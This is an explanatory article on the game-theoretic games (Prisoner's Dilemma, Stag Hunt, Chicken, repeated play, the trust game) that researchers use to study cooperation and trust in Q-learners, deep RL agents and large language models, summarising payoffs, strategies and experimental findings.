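# Games used to study cooperation and trust in learning AI agents

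## Social dilemmas, trust and learning agents

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Researchers who study cooperation among artificial agents have learning programs play small games of this kind and record how they come to play. They keep the games small so that they can set every payoff and use theory to derive a definite prediction to compare with the programs' behaviour. They can also change one payoff or rule to see whether the behaviour depended on it.

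Most of these games contain a social dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if everyone cooperates. Cooperating means choosing an action that helps the group but lowers one's own payoff, while defecting means choosing one that raises one's own payoff but harms the group. Other games require one player to trust another's goodwill or honesty.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a payoff table

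The smallest social dilemma has two players with two actions each, and the best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs below come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

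Each payoff has a conventional name. A player who defects against a cooperator receives the temptation T (4), and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S (0). Both players receive the reward R (3) if they both cooperate and the punishment P (1) if they both defect. Any game with the ordering T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If Column cooperates, Row earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some other action earns more whatever the other players do, so Row doesn't need to predict Column's choice. Column faces the same payoffs, so two self-interested players both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

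A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, since a player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can move from 3 to 4 by defecting. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Self-interest leads the players to mutual defection, which is the only one of the four outcomes in the table that allows such an improvement.

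Researchers define "social dilemma" in different ways. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, trace a strict definition to Dawes, who required that defection dominate and that mutual defection be worse for everyone than some other outcome. Liebrand later dropped the dominance requirement. Leibo and colleagues also use a wider definition, under which R must exceed both P and S, 2R must exceed T + S, and either T > R or P > S must hold. The condition on 2R stops the players from doing better by taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs in the table above, a pair that took turns would share 4 per round, compared with 6 if both always cooperated.

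### Greed, fear and two neighbouring games

The "either/or" in the wide definition separates two reasons for defecting. *Greed* is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R, and *fear* is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of also defecting, P − S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses both words only for these payoff differences, not for emotions, which is the right usage for machines too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, while two other games have one each.

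In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each would like the other to swerve, but a crash is worst for both. Swerving counts as cooperation. With payoffs again from Leibo and colleagues:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
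| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates and the other defects |

The three games differ in how a player's best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the partner will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 3*p* + 1, so defecting is better by 1 at every *p*. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4*p* and defecting earns 2*p* + 1, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. In Chicken, cooperating means giving way. It earns 2*p* + 1 and defecting earns 4*p*, so giving way is better only when *p* is below one half. A self-interested player who defects in the Stag Hunt therefore believes that *p* is at most one half. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no evidence of what the player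 believes about the partner, and a player who gives way in Chicken may simply expect the partner to defect.

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 short scenarios, such as an arms race between two states, each with the payoff structure of a standard game, and tested 15 large language models on them. On average, the models chose the action that maximised total welfare 47% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 57% in the Stag Hunt and 77% in Chicken. The Chicken figure is somewhat inflated because in many of those scenarios, an outcome where one side concedes ties with mutual cooperation for the highest total welfare.

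Results for individual models are more informative than the averages. Gemini 3 Flash chose the welfare-maximising action in only 18% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and DeepSeek V3.2 in 8%, so the two look similar on that game alone. In the Stag Hunt, where greed is absent, Gemini 3 Flash rose to 85% but DeepSeek V3.2 only to 26%. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 87% in Chicken, where fear is absent, so fear seems to account for much more of its defection than greed does. The absolute levels deserve less weight because they vary with the models and with how the games are presented. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a standard one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

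### Cooperation, coordination and trust

Coordination is the problem of choosing compatible actions when the players mostly or fully agree on the goal, as when two people must pick the same meeting place. Players must predict each other's choices but need not sacrifice anything. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that a model that coordinates well may still defect nearly always. Every model scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination, but cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

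Trust means making one's payoff depend on another player's goodwill or honesty, and trustworthiness means not exploiting another player's trust when doing so would raise one's own payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both in a single move. A cooperator shows trust by risking the sucker's payoff and trustworthiness by passing up the temptation payoff. A defector may lack either one, and the move does not show which. In Affonso's data, a trust index ranged from 0.03 to 0.66 and tracked cooperation rates across developers' models, so comparing developers cannot settle whether the models have separate dispositions for trust and trustworthiness or a single disposition behind both.

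To separate trust from cooperation, Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, in *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, built a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which human players decide how far to depend on a partner separately from whether to cooperate. Cooperation sometimes averaged about 95% in this variant, higher than in the standard game. The Stag Hunt isolates trust in another way, because a self-interested player who expects the other to hunt the stag has no reason to hunt hare instead. Skyrms (2003) observes in *The Stag Hunt* that the game keeps its tension between risk and mutual benefit even if a hare hunter does slightly better when the other player hunts the stag than when both hunt hare, as in the table above.

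### Private information and unequal roles

In the games described so far, both players know every payoff, but in many games one player knows something the other does not, such as a card, the level of demand for a product or the value of a good. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1, so neither knows its own valuation until it learns the other's hand. The players exchange messages that nobody can check at the time (cheap talk), and then each proposes a split. They get the best joint result by reporting their hands honestly and giving all the coins to whoever values them more. A poor result can come from greed, a lie or honest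 confusion about who held which hand.

Language models may play badly because they are confused. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to recover hidden facts of a game from a language model's internal activity. The probes usually identified an opponent's card or strategy more accurately than the model did when asked. Acting optimally on the recovered information would have raised the model's payoff in about 95% of games. The main experiments used open models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the gap may be different in the largest systems. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about reading distrust into a bad move, since the model may have usable information about its partner and fail to act on it.

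Players' roles can also differ. In a symmetric game, the players could swap places without changing anything, unlike a regulator and a firm or a lender and a borrower. Cobben and colleagues kept to symmetric games because, when roles are unequal, a difference in behaviour may reflect power or information instead of willingness to cooperate. However, this leaves out the unequal trust often found outside the laboratory, where one side is exposed and the other is free to take advantage.

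Games for learning agents differ in how far the players' interests conflict, who knows what, and whether the roles are equal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, interests conflict sharply, both players know the payoffs, and the roles are equal. In Trust-and-Split, the roles are equal over time and part of the information is hidden.

### Three kinds of learning agent

Fatima and colleagues use "learning" broadly to mean any change in behaviour due to experience. What changes depends on the kind of agent.

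**Tabular Q-learning.** The simplest agent keeps a table with a row for each situation, or *state*, and a column for each action. An entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the long-run payoff of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each round the agent corrects one entry:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the payoff just received, *s′* is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in that state. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and every entry in the table starting at 0, if both players cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation, the entry for cooperating in that state rises to 0.3. If they cooperate again, it rises to 0.597. If they cooperated forever,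 it would approach 30, the discounted sum of a payoff of 3 in every round. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries one at random.

The agent doesn't need to know the rules or its partner's payoffs, but it does need a state, and the designer's choice of state limits what it can learn. An agent whose state is only its own last move cannot reward or punish a partner, because it does not register what the partner did. If the state is both players' last moves, the table has four rows and conditional cooperation (cooperating only if others have cooperated) becomes possible. The learning parameters also affect cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which two Q-learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated most when they kept most of their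 past experience (low α) and gave the future heavy weight (high γ).

Under standard conditions, a single Q-learner in a fixed environment will find the best strategy. Fatima and colleagues point out that this is no longer guaranteed when there are several learners. Each learner bases its estimates on its partner's past behavior, which may have changed because the partner is learning too.

**Deep reinforcement learning.** A table of values becomes impractical when there are too many situations to list. The agents of Leibo and colleagues moved around a small two-dimensional world, received a colour image of 16 by 21 squares at each step and chose among eight actions. Instead of a table, each agent used a neural network that estimated the value of every action from the image. Training adjusts the network's weights to move its estimates towards the same target, *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*), using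 a store of recent experience. Similar images get similar values, so the agent can act sensibly in a position it has never met. Each agent still treats the other as part of the environment, adapting to its changing behaviour without modelling how it learns. Cooperation is also harder to identify in such a world because it is a pattern of behaviour over many steps rather than a single action.

**LLM agents.** A large language model receives the rules and the history as text and replies with a move. In their prompt for simple repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues state the payoffs in sentences, list what both players did in each past round and ask for a single letter. The agent can learn from the growing history in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, but it loses what it learned if the history is deleted. It can also learn through further training on rewards, which changes its weights.

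*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping past attempts in the prompt raised a small open model's success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% on 109 tasks such as repairing code and querying databases. Updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. None of those tasks involved another player who was adapting at the same time, and results in games are less encouraging. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that human groups reliably improved over repeated rounds of a coordination game, while groups of language models stayed at the same level over ten games or got worse.

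Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, studied how the models use the history of earlier rounds. Fifty copies of GPT-5 decided whether to join a shared project at an announced cost, where joining paid more if others joined. In equilibrium the right choice depends only on the current cost, so the order of the costs should not matter, but it did. When players' payoffs depended only weakly on one another's choices, turnout without any history differed from the equilibrium by 6.7 players on average. With three rounds of history, this gap fell to 0.8 when costs rose steadily, but was 7.3 when the same costs jumped up and down in one order. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were extending trends more than reasoning about each other. This is probably right, although the gap was only 3.3 under another order without a steady trend. Extending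 trends is also not obviously a mistake, because if the other 49 players are off the equilibrium, predicting their choices from their record may be the best response.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for optimism. It shows that agents who update their beliefs sensibly from observed moves, and in the long run respond well to those beliefs, end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium without further training. The result applies to infinitely repeated games, so flat results over ten games do not refute it. It also does not guarantee cooperation, since mutual defection is an equilibrium too.

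Training on rewards has a larger effect. Piche and colleagues trained several open models by having each play against itself and making moves more likely when they led to above-average totals for the player who made them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's payoffs started above the level of mutual defection and fell towards it. A different training rule, Advantage Alignment, pushes an agent towards moves that benefit its partner when the agent's own recent results have been good, and towards moves that hurt the partner when they have been bad. Most runs under this rule produced agents that cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors. How cooperatively a model plays before such training is therefore a poor guide to how it will play afterwards.

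## The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and repeatedly

A single Prisoner's Dilemma ends before either player can respond to the other's move. If the same two players play again, a player who defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Repeated play can therefore give self-interested players a reason to cooperate, and it lets researchers observe retaliation and forgiveness.

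### When retaliation can sustain cooperation

Suppose the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and after each round the game continues with a fixed probability δ. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5 and 100 rounds at δ = 0.99. Suppose also that both players follow *grim trigger*, cooperating until either player defects and then defecting forever.

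A player who keeps cooperating expects R now, R with probability δ in the next round, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperating is a best response if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. At δ = 0.75, cooperating is worth 8 and defecting 6. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about 3.3 and defecting about 3.7.

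The argument holds only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know that round 10 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Both will then defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either, and so on back to the first round. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that defecting can be the equilibrium choice even in a repeated game if the players know how many rounds there are.

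A continuation probability above the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because constant mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. The threshold also doesn't depend on S, so it leaves out the risk of cooperating with a defector. That risk matters to a player who thinks the partner follows grim trigger with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. At δ = 0.75, the player's expected payoff is 3 + 5*q* from grim trigger and 4 + 2*q* from always defecting, so cooperation is worth trying only if *q* is above one third. At δ = 0.99, a *q* of just over 1% is enough, while at the threshold of one half the player would have to be certain that the partner follows grim trigger.

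### The classic strategies

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had the programs play one another in two tournaments. *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, won both. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) credits Axelrod's work with popularizing tit-for-tat as a simple and effective strategy. Tit-for-tat can never outscore the partner it is playing. It won on total points by reaching mutual cooperation with many partners, so a different set of entrants could have produced a different winner.

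Any strategy that depends only on the previous round can be written as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round, plus a fifth for the opening move. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the player's own move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and the partner defected.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
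| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Win-stay lose-shift* opens with cooperation, repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R, and changes its move after P or S. As long as both players cooperate, it looks exactly like tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperating. The differences appear after a mistake. Suppose that one of two identical players defects once by accident:

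- Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting and average 1.5 per round instead of 2.
- Two grim-trigger players defect forever and earn 1 per round.
- Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

This quick recovery lets a partner who always defects exploit win-stay lose-shift every second round. The punishment is also mild, because a deliberate defector earns 3 and then 1, whereas a cooperator earns 2 in each round. The totals are equal, but the second round may never come, so with these payoffs win-stay lose-shift cannot deter defection at any δ below 1, though it can if R is close enough to T.

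Probabilities between 0 and 1 allow subtler strategies. For example, a player might cooperate with probability 0.8 after CC, 0.3 after CD, 0.5 after DC and 0 after DD. In a very long game, a partner who always defects against this player earns 1 per round, while one who always cooperates earns about 1.43. The partner does better by always cooperating, but the player then earns about 2.29, so the player's gain over mutual defection is three times the partner's. Game theorists call this *extortion*.

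### Q-learners compared with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learners with people under the same payoffs. It keeps T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, sets R to 32, 40 or 48, and uses four continuation probabilities. The discount factor in a Q-learner's update rule serves as δ. The thresholds for δ are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 respectively, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation in every treatment except R = 32 with δ = 0.5.

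Each Q-learner's state was both players' last moves, so it could learn any deterministic strategy with a memory of one round. Each pair of learners played together, making random exploratory moves less and less often, until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds or they had played a billion rounds. The researchers then switched off learning and recorded 1,000 rounds for each pair, with 1,000 pairs per treatment. For the human data, they ran four treatments with 240 participants and took results for the other eight from earlier laboratory studies. People played several games, changing partners after each one.

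The table gives the share of cooperative moves, with Q-learners first and people second.

| Continuation probability | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.4% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than Q-learners in all twelve treatments, although four of the differences were not statistically significant. In most cases, both groups cooperated more as R and δ rose. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise found correlations above 0.8 between the cooperation rates of Q-learners and people across different versions of the game. The behaviour of Q-learners therefore indicates fairly well which conditions favour cooperation, but not how much people will cooperate.

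The treatment with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 is the most puzzling. Cooperation is worth trying there if a player thinks the partner is at least about 27% likely to follow grim trigger. People cooperated 60% of the time, but Q-learners almost never did. The learners probably seldom happened to cooperate with each other for long enough to raise their estimates of cooperation's value. A calculation of risk can't explain their behavior, because a Q-learner has no beliefs about its partner on which to base one.

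More exploration increased cooperation only where cooperation was already attractive. In the main experiment, random moves alone would lead the learners to try each entry in their tables an average of about 20 times. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, Q-learners overtook people's cooperation rate by two to four percentage points at δ = 0.95 with R at 40 or 48. But at δ = 0.90 with R = 40, the learners' cooperation rate fell from 39% to about 20%.

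The learners also punished differently from people. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, 64% of them had learned to always cooperate after mutual defection and never otherwise, a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call *win-shift lose-shift*. Two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. The cooperation rate fell from 66% to 60% as δ rose from 0.90 to 0.95 because this strategy became more common.

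Such a strategy can arise when two learners start out defecting in every situation. Their estimated value of defecting after mutual defection may fall below their estimated value of cooperating. If both switch to cooperating at about the same time, they earn R, which reinforces the switch. But they still defect after mutual cooperation, so the cycle starts again. The strategy is never an equilibrium, because either player could defect in the cooperative rounds and collect 50 instead of R.

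Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants made up 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies in the four treatments with the highest R and δ. Q-learners in fixed pairs hardly ever learned grim trigger. But the people changed partners and the Q-learners did not, so this difference is not good evidence that the algorithms are more forgiving. When Kasberger and colleagues reshuffled Q-learners within groups of ten after each game, as laboratories do with people, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation also stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. The finding that Q-learners cooperate less than people therefore seems robust, but the punishments they learn depend heavily on how the experimenter pairs them.

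The effect of the learning rate also varies between studies. Zheng and colleagues found that slow-learning, far-sighted Q-learners cooperated, which they attribute to win-stay lose-shift. But in the treatments that most favour cooperation, Kasberger and colleagues found that about 70% of learners always defected at the lowest learning rate tested, compared with about 20% at higher rates. The two sets of experiments used different payoffs, and only Kasberger and colleagues let exploration decay towards zero, so neither result gives a general rule.

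### Learners that allow for their partner's learning

Q-learners of this sort are *independent learners*, meaning that each treats its partner as part of the environment. Foerster and colleagues studied independent learners that directly adjust their probabilities of cooperating, in small steps that raise their expected payoff. Early in training, the partner's moves hardly depend on what the learner did before. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting then gains the learner 1 per round and barely lowers its later payoffs, so it shifts towards defection. The partner does the same, and soon there is little cooperation left to reciprocate. Most runs ended in mutual defection, even though the learners calculated the direction of each step exactly.

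The remedy that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), changes what the learner tries to improve. Write *x* and *y* for the strategies of the learner and its partner, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected long-run payoffs. An independent learner adjusts *x* to raise V₁(*x*, *y*). A LOLA learner adjusts *x* to raise V₁(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*), where Δ*y* is the step that the partner is about to take to raise V₂. For small steps this is approximately

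V₁(*x*, *y*) + Δ*y* · ∇V₁,

where ∇V₁ measures how the learner's payoff responds to changes in the partner's strategy. The learner can influence Δ*y* through its own strategy. If it cooperates mainly after the partner has cooperated, cooperation pays the partner better and the partner's next step goes towards cooperation, which benefits the learner. The added term therefore rewards reciprocity for its effect on the partner's learning. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

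Two LOLA learners came to play something close to tit-for-tat. According to the summary in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), each was very likely to cooperate after the other cooperated and to defect after the other defected. Each was still maximising its own payoff, so neither was altruistic. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a round-robin tournament against other learning methods.

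LOLA has two weaknesses. In its basic form, it needs to know the partner's strategy, though Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates this from play. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. This inconsistency may be why LOLA can push learners away from outcomes that would otherwise be stable. *COLA* (2022) removes the inconsistency. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024), another successor, assumes that the partner is a Q-learner.

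Later methods do not need a formula for the partner's next step. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), the learner reads a long history of play that contains traces of how its partner has been learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this further. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks that predict what comes next from the whole history of the game. During training, an agent played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against opponents with randomly drawn strategies. Each of these strategies consisted of an opening probability and four probabilities like those in the table of classic strategies. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

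These agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms. When Weis and colleagues told the agents who they were playing, or removed the random opponents, they ended in mutual defection. The explanation runs through extortion, and the researchers tested it in stages:

1. An agent trained only against random opponents learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
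2. A new agent trained against this adaptable one learned to extort it, because an adaptable player gives in when giving in pays.
3. Two extorting agents trained against each other pushed each other towards cooperation.

The staged tests support this account better than the final cooperation rate alone would. But the networks were small and the Prisoner's Dilemma was the only game used, so it is still unknown whether the mechanism works in more complex settings.

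Opponent shaping could matter for language models, which also adapt to the history in their prompt. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) already applies it to them. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a method from the same line of work, to turn language models into conditional cooperators. Ordinary training drove their models to mutual defection, which is the same problem independent learners have, in a much larger network.

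### How language models play the repeated game

Early studies found that language models cooperated often but adjusted little to the game. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 cooperated with cooperative partners but kept defecting against a partner that had defected only once. In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2023), an earlier version of the Q-learner study, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues had ChatGPT play under the same payoffs and found that its cooperation barely changed with R or δ.

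In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) set Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that defected at random at various rates. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and rarely retaliated when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. The opponents' moves didn't depend on the model's, so neither retaliation nor forgiveness could change how they played, and defecting every time would have earned the most. The study is good evidence about how the models reacted to defection, but it can't show whether they used reciprocity to influence a partner.

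Some models still cooperate excessively in more recent tests. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told open models that their opponent would change from round to round, which removes most of the reason to cooperate. People cooperated 28.5% of the time in this setting, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. However, most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected in a one-shot game.

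The largest study of memory in the repeated game is *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. The prompt gave a continuation probability of 99%, well above the threshold, which is again one half, so cooperation was easy to sustain in theory. Liu and colleagues also instructed each player to maximise its long-run total and to reason before moving. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times with seven open models. The table shows average cooperation rates for some of these settings.

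| Past rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | The other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 82% | 3% to 54% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 36% | 94% | about 100% |
| 10 | 23% | 96% | 100% |
| 40 | 12% | 91% | 100% |
| 80 | 21% | 85% | 100% |

With a single past round visible, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time. This fits the theory, since a player with no history cannot reward or punish. But longer histories reduced cooperation in two of the models, severely in GPT-OSS-20B and slightly in Mistral-7B. The "curse" in the title comes mostly from the study's three games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Across all four games, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

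Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that a long history makes further defection more likely by keeping both in the prompt. A short history would then work like forgiveness, because the defection soon drops out of the prompt. When they tested another game, replacing most of an 80-round history with invented rounds of mutual cooperation restored much of the lost cooperation. Prompt length alone therefore can't explain the loss, at least in that game.

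Reasoning also affected cooperation, though less simply than the study's summary suggests. When given 80 rounds of history and no written reasoning, Mistral-7B cooperated fully, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate still fell to 25%. The effect was larger with no history: Gemma-3-12B cooperated 99.9% of the time when it answered directly and 2.7% when it reasoned first. Reasoning probably led it to the argument for defecting in a one-shot game, which is sound if a player can't see what its partner has done.

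The researchers then trained Mistral-7B further on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. Its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose to 100% at every history length they tested, including 80 rounds, where it had been 85%. They selected the examples for their reasoning style, not the move chosen, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate more than it learned to think ahead. It also played only copies of itself, so the 100% rate doesn't show whether it would still retaliate against a defector.

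### What the game reveals and what it hides

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can reveal four traits, each corresponding to part of a strategy's list of probabilities. A nice player is never the first to defect, so it cooperates on the opening move and after CC. A retaliatory player seldom cooperates after CD, while a forgiving one returns to cooperation after CD or DD. An exploitative player keeps defecting after DC, when its partner has cooperated and received nothing for it.

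Researchers can measure all four only if every outcome occurs. Two copies of a cooperative model may both cooperate for 500 rounds, but they would do the same whether they were playing always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift. Researchers can tell these strategies apart by using a scripted partner or introducing a deliberate mistake. Kasberger and colleagues, for instance, forced some Q-learners to deviate at random moments to estimate how the partners would respond.

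Even a complete list of probabilities doesn't explain why a player made a move. A player who defects after CD may be trying to change the partner's behaviour, or may have given up on the partner and be protecting itself. With only two moves, a player can't punish a small offence lightly or test a partner it doubts with a small favour. Because the roles are equal and both players know the payoffs, the game can't be used to study one-sided dependence or lying about the facts.

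Language models pose a further problem because the Prisoner's Dilemma is famous. A Q-learner that arrives at tit-for-tat must have learned it from its payoffs, but a language model may be drawing on training text that describes it as a good strategy. Liu and colleagues labelled the moves A0 and A1, but payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0 are still easy to recognise. Cooperation in this game may not carry over to others. With 80 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100% of the time in their Prisoner's Dilemma but only 4% of the time in their three-player public goods game. Familiarity may not be the reason, since the games also differ in payoffs and number of players.

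## The trust game

The trust game, or *investment game*, splits the single move of the Prisoner's Dilemma into two decisions, whether to trust and whether to repay trust, and gives each to a different player. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced it in 1995 as an economics experiment with people.

### The rules and the prediction

The first player, the *investor*, has $10 and chooses how much to send to the second player, the *trustee*. The experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then chooses how much of the tripled amount to return and keeps the rest. If the investor sends *s* and the trustee returns *r*, the investor ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the trustee with 3*s* − *r*. Some versions also give the trustee $10 to keep.

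Suppose the investor sends $5, so the trustee receives $15. If the trustee returns $7, the investor ends with $12 and the trustee with $8. If the trustee returns nothing, they end with $5 and $15. If the investor had sent nothing, they would have had $10 and $0.

Theory predicts that a self-interested trustee will return nothing, however much it receives, because there is no later round and every dollar it returns is a dollar lost. An investor who foresees this expects to lose whatever it sends, so it sends nothing. The players end with $10 between them, instead of the $30 they would have had if the investor had sent everything.

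In human experiments, investors send an average of about 50% of their money and trustees return about 37% of what they receive, according to the 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues. When the experimenter triples the investment, the investor breaks even if the trustee returns one third. If the multiplier is *g* instead of 3, the break-even share is 1/*g*. At 37%, an investor gets back $1.11 for each dollar sent, a small profit.

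### Separate scores for trust and trustworthiness

Because the roles are unequal, the amount the investor sends can measure trust, and the share the trustee returns can measure trustworthiness. Researchers use the share because the amount returned depends on how much the trustee received. They can also have one agent play both roles and give it a separate score for each. One agent might send $8 as investor and return nothing as trustee, while another sends $1 but returns half of what it receives.

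A trustee who receives nothing cannot show whether it is trustworthy, so a population of wary investors yields little evidence about trustees. Researchers can avoid such problems by using scripted partners. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, a 2025 study of role-playing language models, pairs model investors with trustees that follow fixed scripts, so every investor can face the same behaviour.

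### Control games for generosity and risk

An investor may send money because it is generous or likes to gamble, rather than because it trusts the other player. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) brings together control games from earlier human studies that help separate these motives.

The *dictator game* controls for generosity by keeping the tripled transfer but not letting the trustee return anything. In the human study that Xie and colleagues cite, people sent $6.0 on average in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game. Generosity could therefore account for about 60% of what they sent in the trust game, and the chance of a return for the other $2.4.

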